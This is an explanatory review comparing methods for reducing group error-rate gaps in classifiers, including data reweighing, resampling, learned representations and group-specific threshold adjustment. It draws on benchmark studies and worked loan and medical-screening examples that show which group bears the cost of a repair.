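| Method | Rank on TPR gap | Rank on average odds difference | Rank on accuracy | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
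| Kamiran–Calders weights | 7 | 5 | 4 | 13% |
| Disparate impact remover | 7 | 6 | 3 | 27% |
| Learned fair representations | 3 | 2 | 14 | 10% |
| Optimized pre-processing | 9 | 9 | 10 | 20% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6% |
| Fairway | 10 | 9 | 2 | 30% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4% |

Learned fair representations had some of the smallest gaps but caused large falls in performance in 89% of cases. This fits Oldfield and colleagues' finding that the method gave nearly everyone the same label. Fair-SMOTE did worse than Yu and colleagues' results on Adult and COMPAS would suggest, perhaps partly because it tends to overshoot when the initial gap is small.

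The Kamiran–Calders weights were the most dependable method. Their results fell in the win-win or good region in 77% of runs, more than any other method's, and in at least 61% for every pair of measures. They significantly lowered performance in only 27% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the weights do not change features or labels and so add no noise. However, 12% of runs with the weights were lose-lose.

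Fairway had the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy in 30% of cases, more than any other method, but it also tunes the model's training, so it isn't purely a pre-processing method. The best method depended heavily on the task. Optimized pre-processing had the best trade-off in 77% of cases on COMPAS when sex was the protected attribute, but never on Adult or German Credit. Results were generally better on COMPAS, where the two labels are nearly balanced, than on Bank Marketing, where 87% of clients have a negative label.

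### Adjusting thresholds after training

Equalized-odds post-processing looks mediocre in that table, but Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had treated it unfairly in two ways.

The first mistake was to compare methods at different gaps. Researchers usually made post-processing reach exact equality while other methods left some gap. In the worked example, threshold adjustment can reach an accuracy of 0.767 with exact equality and 0.773 with a gap of 0.117. A repair with an accuracy of 0.773 and a gap of 0.117 would seem to beat threshold adjustment at exact equality, although thresholds set for the same gap would match it.

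The second mistake was to start from different models. A researcher who repairs a strong model and adjusts the thresholds of a weak one will wrongly attribute the stronger model's accuracy to the repair.

A third difference is that the AI Fairness 360 version Chen and colleagues tested changes finished yes-or-no predictions at random instead of moving a threshold on the scores. To raise B's acceptances in the worked example, it must choose at random from all 350 rejected members, most of whom score only 0.08. Achieving exact equalized odds this way lowers accuracy to 0.687, compared with 0.767 using thresholds. A poor result for this version is therefore weak evidence about threshold adjustment in general.

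#### Unprocessing

To compare models fairly, Cruz and Hardt undo each repair's effect on the decisions, which they call unprocessing. They keep the repaired model's scores but choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap in error rates.

In the worked example, the reweighed classifier has an accuracy of 0.76 at a threshold of 0.5. Its scores are 0.73, 0.45 and 0.13 in group A and 0.89, 0.57 and 0.15 in group B. With a threshold of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, it accepts exactly the people the original classifier accepted, and its accuracy returns to 0.79. Reweighing changed where the cut-off fell in each group's ranking but not the ranking itself, so either model can reach every point on the frontier with new thresholds.

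#### The experiment

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a US census survey. The tasks cover income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment, and each has between 0.6 million and 2.3 million records. The groups were white, Black, Asian and other. Cruz and Hardt repeated all five tasks with only the two largest groups and added a medical survey of 49,075 people, for a total of 11 tests.

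For each test they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with randomly chosen settings. They then took these steps:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models on validation data.
2. Pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Adjust that model's group thresholds on the validation data for every allowed gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 original models.

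In all 11 tests, the most accurate model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. The data repairs did poorly by comparison. Learned fair representations reached small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

This agrees with an older theorem by Hardt and colleagues that adjusting a model's thresholds is close to the best any method can do if the model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Theorists have built examples where threshold adjustment falls well short, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. However, all the data were tables, mostly very large ones, so the result may not hold for images or for a few hundred records. The medical survey gave wide confidence intervals. The two-group versions were also an easy test, since the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 in four of the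 five.

The main limitation for someone choosing a data repair is that Cruz and Hardt tested only two: learned fair representations and Correlation Remover, which removes the linear relationship between features and group. They did not test reweighing, resampling or relabelling. Their result probably extends to weights, because with a flexible model weights act as group-specific cut-offs, so they cannot beat the best cut-offs. Zeng and colleagues' theorem shows that resampling can match the best cut-offs if an engineer chooses the cell sizes correctly.

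Data repair had one success, on the commuting and employment tasks, where the most accurate model was trained on data from Correlation Remover. Its advantage was better scores, and Cruz and Hardt still had to adjust its thresholds to get the best trade-offs. Some fairness methods that act during training also gave higher test accuracy than ordinary models, perhaps because they use more computing time. One took about ten times as long to train as the model it was based on.

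### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly favour adjustment after training, with some warnings about how to do it.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared eight repair methods on synthetic data generated with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. They used four datasets, three kinds of model, 12 levels of privacy and 20 random seeds. For each setting, they measured how far the best method of each type was from perfect performance with no gap between groups, measuring the gap in either TPRs or selection rates. Post-processing came closer than data repair in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, though the average difference in distance was only 0.02.

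The comparison used the best method of each type, chosen by final score, which favors the type with more candidates. It included three data repairs and two post-processing methods, so the bias, if anything, helped the data repairs. The post-processing methods had access to real records for tuning, but using private synthetic records instead led to the same conclusion.

Reweighing was the steadiest of the three data repairs. It narrowed selection-rate gaps more than TPR gaps, as its design would suggest. The disparate impact remover changed little. Learned fair representations brought both gaps near zero but greatly reduced accuracy. On COMPAS, they occasionally eliminated one of the two labels, so a classifier had nothing to learn.

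Jiang and Dobriban look for the best combination of TPR and FPR that each group's scores allow, then randomise between thresholds to reach it. On COMPAS and census income data, their method met approximate limits on selection rates, error rates and positive predictive value all at once, with close to the minimum possible loss of accuracy.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies a standard threshold-adjustment tool from the Fairlearn toolkit to 21 combinations of model and dataset, with less encouraging results. Thresholds set for equalized odds narrowed the gap in 15 combinations and widened it in six. Three of the six used random forests. The tool had chosen its thresholds on the training records, which a forest fits almost perfectly, so the thresholds worked poorly on new records. In two cases where thresholds for equal selection rates had widened a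 forest's gap, choosing them on held-out records narrowed it instead. In the other three equalized-odds failures, the initial gap was 0.073 or less, which left little room for improvement.

Small groups also distorted the figures. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and excluding these groups reduced one model's equalized-odds gap from 1.0 to 0.296.

The same study reports that equalising selection rates lowered accuracy by up to 0.159 on a dataset of law students. That figure overstates the effect of the fairness constraint, because the original models used the default threshold while the tool maximised balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally however rare one of them is. Part of the loss comes from this change of goal. The study has no unconstrained model that maximises balanced accuracy, so the size of that part can't be determined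 from its results.

None of these three studies compares reweighting or resampling with thresholds set to reach the same gap on equally good scores. An organisation can make this comparison with little extra work by training one model on the original data and another on the pre-processed data, using the same algorithm. It then tunes both models' thresholds on validation data to the same gap tolerance and compares their accuracy on test data. If the model trained on the original data is as accurate, pre-processing has offered no benefit over adjusting thresholds alone.

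### When repairing the data still makes sense

Weights and relabelling, unlike group-specific thresholds, don't require the lender to know each applicant's group. This advantage is smaller than it once seemed, because some newer post-processing methods don't need the group either. *CAFP* (2026), for example, queries the model twice for each person, once as a member of each group, and averages the two predictions.

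In the worked example, if score band and group were the only inputs, averaging would give the same scores as training without a group column. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 would then narrow the TPR gap as much as using the Kamiran–Calders weights without that column, and accuracy would be 0.77 either way.

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives a post-processing algorithm that works whether or not the protected group is known. When the group is known, strengthening the adjustment typically moves the gap steadily in one direction, so a simple search finds the right setting. When it is unknown, the gap may shrink and then grow again, so the engineer has to try a grid of settings. Both cases need some records with known groups for tuning.

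It also matters which parts of the system an organisation controls. An organisation that only releases data has no thresholds to adjust. A company that buys scores from a vendor can adjust its own thresholds but not the training data, and the vendor may retrain the model without notice.

Biased labels are the best reason to change the training data, provided the change actually corrects them. Training on corrected labels improves the model's scores, which no choice of threshold can do. Defrance and colleagues included a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels in their benchmark so that researchers could measure accuracy against the unbiased ones.

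Rebalancing biased records can hide bias rather than remove it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

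## Checking which group bears the cost

An error-rate gap can close because the worse-off group's error rates improve, the better-off group's get worse, or both. An auditor who sees only the size of the gap before and after a repair cannot tell which of these happened.

### Dividing a gap reduction

With B's TPR subtracted from A's,

reduction in the TPR gap = rise in B's TPR + fall in A's TPR.

Dividing each term by the total gives the share that comes from each group. All four repairs in this table narrow a TPR gap from 0.20 to 0.05.

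| What happens | TPR in A, before / after | TPR in B, before / after | Share from B's gain | Share from A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B gains | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
| B gains and A loses | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 67% | 33% |
| Only A loses | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0% | 100% |
| Both lose | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.50 | −67% | 167% |

A share above 100% means that both groups moved in the same direction. The same division works for FPRs.

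In the worked example, the Kamiran–Calders weights raise B's TPR from 0.40 to 0.80 and lower A's from 0.85 to 0.667. The gap moves by 0.583, from 0.45 to −0.133, and B's gain accounts for 69% of that. This split makes the repair look better than it is, because the gap changed sign. B's gain alone would have cut the gap to 0.05, and A's loss then pushed it past zero to 0.133 in B's favor. When a gap changes sign, it helps to calculate the effect of each group's change alone.

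### The table to ask for

Rates also hide how many people are involved. An auditor should therefore ask for a count of changed decisions in each group-label cell, from running the original and the repaired classifier on the same held-out people. For the Kamiran–Calders weights in the worked example, it looks like this:

| Group and label | People | Accepted before / after | Newly accepted | Newly rejected | Who is helped or harmed |
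|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 300 | 255 / 200 | 0 | 55 | 55 lose a loan they would have repaid |
| A, unqualified | 300 | 95 / 50 | 0 | 45 | 45 lose a loan they would not have repaid |
| B, qualified | 100 | 40 / 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 gain a loan they will repay |
| B, unqualified | 300 | 10 / 70 | 60 | 0 | 60 gain a loan they will not repay |

More qualified people lose a loan (55) than gain one (40), even though B's gain accounts for most of the change in the TPR gap. A has three times as many qualified members, so a smaller change in its rate affects more people. The lender still makes 400 loans, but the number going to people who will repay falls from 295 to 280. Whether the 60 unqualified members of B are better off depends on how a default would affect them.

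New acceptances and new rejections need separate columns because they can cancel out. If a repair accepts 30 qualified members of B whom the original classifier rejected, and rejects 30 others whom the original accepted, B's TPR stays the same while 60 people get a different decision. Many training programs produce a slightly different model on each run, so some decisions would change even without the repair. Retraining the original classifier with a new random seed shows how many.

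The rows for people with negative labels matter as much as the others. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six post-processing methods on a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will finish their programmes. Advisors contact students who such a model predicts will not finish. One method nearly closed the TPR gap between women and men by raising both rates, from 0.966 to 0.998 for women and from 0.931 to 0.995 for men. But the FPR also rose, from 0.561 to 0.837 for women and from 0.406 to 0.734 for men, so many more struggling students would not have heard from an advisor.

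Another of the six methods changed 706 of 42,138 predictions when applied to domestic and international students. All 706 changes raised the predicted success of international students, whose rate of positive predictions was already higher, because the program treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. Any table of changed decisions would make this mistake obvious. McConvey and colleagues built their own model to stand in for the college's commercial one, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

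### When a small group has more cases

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Amalia Ionescu and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center examined which group is worse off under the Kamiran–Calders weights. They used simulated data, in which the true labels are known. A positive label means a person has some condition, such as an illness, so a false negative is a missed case.

Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population. The condition affected about 10% of group B and either 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, giving six combinations. For each one, the researchers generated 10,000 records, trained classifiers on 70% of them with and without weights, and tested them on the rest at a threshold of 0.5. They repeated this 3,000 times.

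The weights made almost no difference when the condition was equally common in both groups. When it was more common in one group, they narrowed the gap in false-negative rates, partly because the models missed more cases in that group. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

| Group with the higher prevalence | Prevalence, this group / the other | Rise in its false-negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
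|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 13.5% / 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% of the population | 13.5% / 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% of the population | 10% / 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% of the population | 10% / 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the classifier missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without weights and 36.8% with them. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, and 74% of that reduction came from the increase in the minority's miss rate. The corresponding share was 42% when the groups were equal in size and 15% when the higher-prevalence group was the majority.

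Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points with every classifier, so accuracy alone would not reveal the shift in missed cases between groups. By the figures in the first row, in a population of 10,000, the 2,000 minority members have about 16 more missed cases and the 8,000 majority members have about 17 fewer, so the changes nearly cancel out in the total.

#### Why the smaller group pays more

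In a logistic regression that fits the data well and has a group column, the weights move each group's log-odds by

log-odds of the overall prevalence − log-odds of the group's prevalence.

The larger group contributes more to the overall prevalence, so its own prevalence is closer to the overall figure and the smaller group's has further to move. For the group with more cases, the shift was −0.26 when it was the minority, −0.16 to −0.18 when the groups were equal in size, and −0.07 when it was the majority. The damage also depends on how many true cases score just above the threshold, which is why the two rows for equal-sized groups differ despite similar shifts.

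The other five classifiers followed the same pattern, with the minority's false-negative rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree's results are a reason not to apply weights by default. When the minority had the higher prevalence, the tree had a gap of only 0.3 points without weights, and adding them created a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction.

#### What the simulation leaves out

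The direction of these effects follows from the formula, so it should hold widely when labels are correct and the classifier uses a group column. Their sizes are less general. The simulated features separated cases from non-cases unusually well, with an AUC of about 0.96 for logistic regression, and were unrelated to group, which is rare in real data. The researchers also tried only one threshold, and a hospital screening for an uncommon illness would often choose one well below 0.5. They did not compare the weights with any other repair.

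### Postpartum depression

The most important simplification is that every simulated label is correct. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show how much this matters. In the United States, mothers from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated for it, so medical records may miss many of their cases. Researchers disagree about whether its true prevalence differs by race and ethnicity.

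Suppose 20% of the mothers in the training data belong to a minority, and 13.5% of minority mothers have the condition, compared with 10% of the others. If the records are accurate, the weights multiply the minority's odds of having the condition by 0.77, and the classifier misses more of its cases. If the records contain only half of the minority's cases, its recorded prevalence is 6.75%, so the weights multiply its recorded odds by 1.42 and the classifier finds more of its cases. Fully correcting the under-recording would take a factor of at least 2, so the weights correct only part of it.

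The repair could therefore harm or help these mothers, and a hospital can't tell which from medical records alone. The table of changed decisions has the same weakness, since it would count a depressed mother without a diagnosis as a false positive. The hospital could find out by giving the same screening questionnaire to a random sample of mothers from every group.

In a 2024 study of real patients, which shares several authors with the simulation, reweighing reduced missed cases in groups whose risk the original models had underestimated, but it led to underestimates of risk for other groups.

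### Is reducing bias a zero-sum game?

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same trade-off in real data. They applied eight repair methods to Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and a US survey of medical spending, using four kinds of model. This gave 32 tasks with groups defined by one characteristic and 12 with groups defined by two. They ran each method on 20 random splits and counted an effect only if it was statistically significant. The positive label was always the favourable one.

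Across the 256 combinations of method and single-characteristic task, the better-off group's TPR fell in 51% and rose in 7%, while the worse-off group's TPR rose in 55% and fell in 4%. The Kamiran–Calders weights never raised the better-off group's TPR or lowered the worse-off group's.

The next table breaks down the average change in the TPR gap for four of the methods. LTDD removes the parts of features that it identifies as biased.

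| Method | TPR in better-off group, before / after | TPR in worse-off group, before / after | Share from the worse-off group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran–Calders weights | 0.704 / 0.646 | 0.605 / 0.661 | 49% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.704 / 0.669 | 0.605 / 0.687 | 70% |
| LTDD | 0.704 / 0.659 | 0.605 / 0.649 | 49% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.704 / 0.660 | 0.605 / 0.631 | 37% |

Chen and colleagues' term for this pattern, "zero-sum", is too strong, because it implies that one group's gains equal the other's losses. With Fair-SMOTE, the average gain was more than twice the average loss. The study also compares rates, and equal changes in rates can affect very different numbers of people. It also found that larger fairness improvements went with larger losses for the better-off group and larger gains for the other. This nearly follows from the definition of the gap as the difference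 between the two groups' rates.

When two characteristics, such as sex and race, defined four groups, the most favoured group usually lost and the least favoured usually gained. Results for the two in between were mixed. Under the Kamiran–Calders weights, the TPR of the second-least favoured group rose in three of the 12 tasks and fell in three. A table with only two groups would not have shown those losses.

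In earlier research on images, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) reported in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that fairness methods lowered performance for every group, most of all for the best-performing one. They attribute this to large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do badly on new images. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training error averaged 9% and the effects were similar on training and test data, which may explain why the worse-off groups kept their gains.

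#### Repairing only one group's decisions

One proposed remedy is to apply a repair only to the worse-off group and leave the other group's predictions unchanged. A test compared this one-sided approach with applying the repair to everyone, using MirrorFair, which trains one model on the original data and another on a counterfactual version, then combines their predictions. The one-sided version gave the better-off group a higher TPR in 16 of 32 tasks and a lower TPR in one. The worse-off group did equally well in 31 tasks, and accuracy was unchanged in 28.

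Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, the remedy widened the TPR gap in seven tasks and narrowed it in two. It also raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points over the original model, while ordinary MirrorFair raised it by 2.3. Chen and colleagues call the difference marginal, but for a lender with 10,000 applicants it means about 100 more loans. A lender with a fixed budget could make those loans only by turning down other applicants.

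Weights can have the same effect if the model is flexible and has a group column. In the worked example, an engineer could give every record in A a weight of 1 and use the Kamiran–Calders weights only in B. B's TPR would rise to 0.80 as before, while A's would stay at 0.85. The lender would make 500 loans instead of 400.

### When the classifier cannot see the group

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, study the decision rule with the lowest expected error cost among those that keep a gap in TPR, FPR or selection rate within a tolerance. They prove that if the rule can use group membership, it never lowers the targeted rate in the group where that rate was lower before the repair, and never raises it in the other group. The share of accepted people who are qualified moves in the opposite direction. In the worked example, the Kamiran–Calders weights lower this share from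 80% to 53% in B and raise it from 73% to 80% in A. A lender would then see more defaults in B and might come to regard the whole group as riskier.

If the rule cannot use group membership, both groups can gain or both can lose. The rule then adjusts the threshold according to how typical a person's features are of each group, and some people resemble the group they don't belong to. Suppose a lender raises the threshold for applicants who went to private school. It now rejects more qualified applicants from both groups. The TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.60 in A and from 0.60 to 0.55 in B, so the gap narrows from 0.20 to 0.05, but no qualified person is better off.

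The opposite happened in the earlier version of the worked example, which had no group column. There, the weights raised the TPR from 0.667 to 0.85 in A and from 0.40 to 0.80 in B. Removing the group column therefore doesn't reliably protect either group, and the auditor still has to count the results for each one.

### The objection to levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making some people worse off and nobody better off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that common fairness measures allow and even reward this. One of their examples is cancer screening. If a test finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, missing more cancers in the first group would equalise the rates without finding any more in the second. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023)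 found that measures for several groups at once can have the same flaw, with apparent gains in fairness hiding losses in the best-performing groups.

Mittelstadt and his co-authors would set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. In the worked example, a lender might require a TPR of at least 0.80 in each group. FairBalance meets that minimum, but B's TPR is too low with the original classifier, and A's is too low with the Kamiran–Calders weights. The lender would also need to set a maximum FPR, because a classifier that accepts everybody meets any minimum TPR.

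There are good replies to the objection, but they justify only some losses. First, the better-off group may have had no right to its advantage. If managers recorded unqualified men as qualified out of favouritism, a repair that rejects those men takes away nothing they were owed. Second, when a lender can make only 400 loans, more loans for B must mean fewer for A, so a rule that A may never lose would preserve the original division. Third, institutions owe people fair treatment, and a lender treats qualified members of B unfairly if it knowingly rejects them four times as often as qualified members of A, even if closing the gap lowers the total number of good loans.

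These replies support redistribution, where one group's loss makes another's gain possible, or the removal of an unfair advantage, but none of them justifies missing cancers in one group when that helps nobody in the other. An auditor can therefore usefully ask whether the worse-off group could have had the same gain with a smaller loss to others.

In the worked example, whether anyone has to lose a loan depends on the lender's budget. If the lender can make 500 loans, the Kamiran–Calders weights reject 55 qualified members of A unnecessarily, because FairBalance gives B exactly the same decisions without rejecting them. If it can make only 400, someone has to lose a loan. The lender could close the TPR gap by accepting the top band of both groups, plus 23 people from A's middle band and 77 from B's, chosen at random. About 42 qualified members of A would then lose a loan, and about 31 qualified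 members of B would gain one. The Kamiran–Calders weights take loans from 13 more qualified members of A and give loans to nine more in B, which reopens the gap in B's favor.
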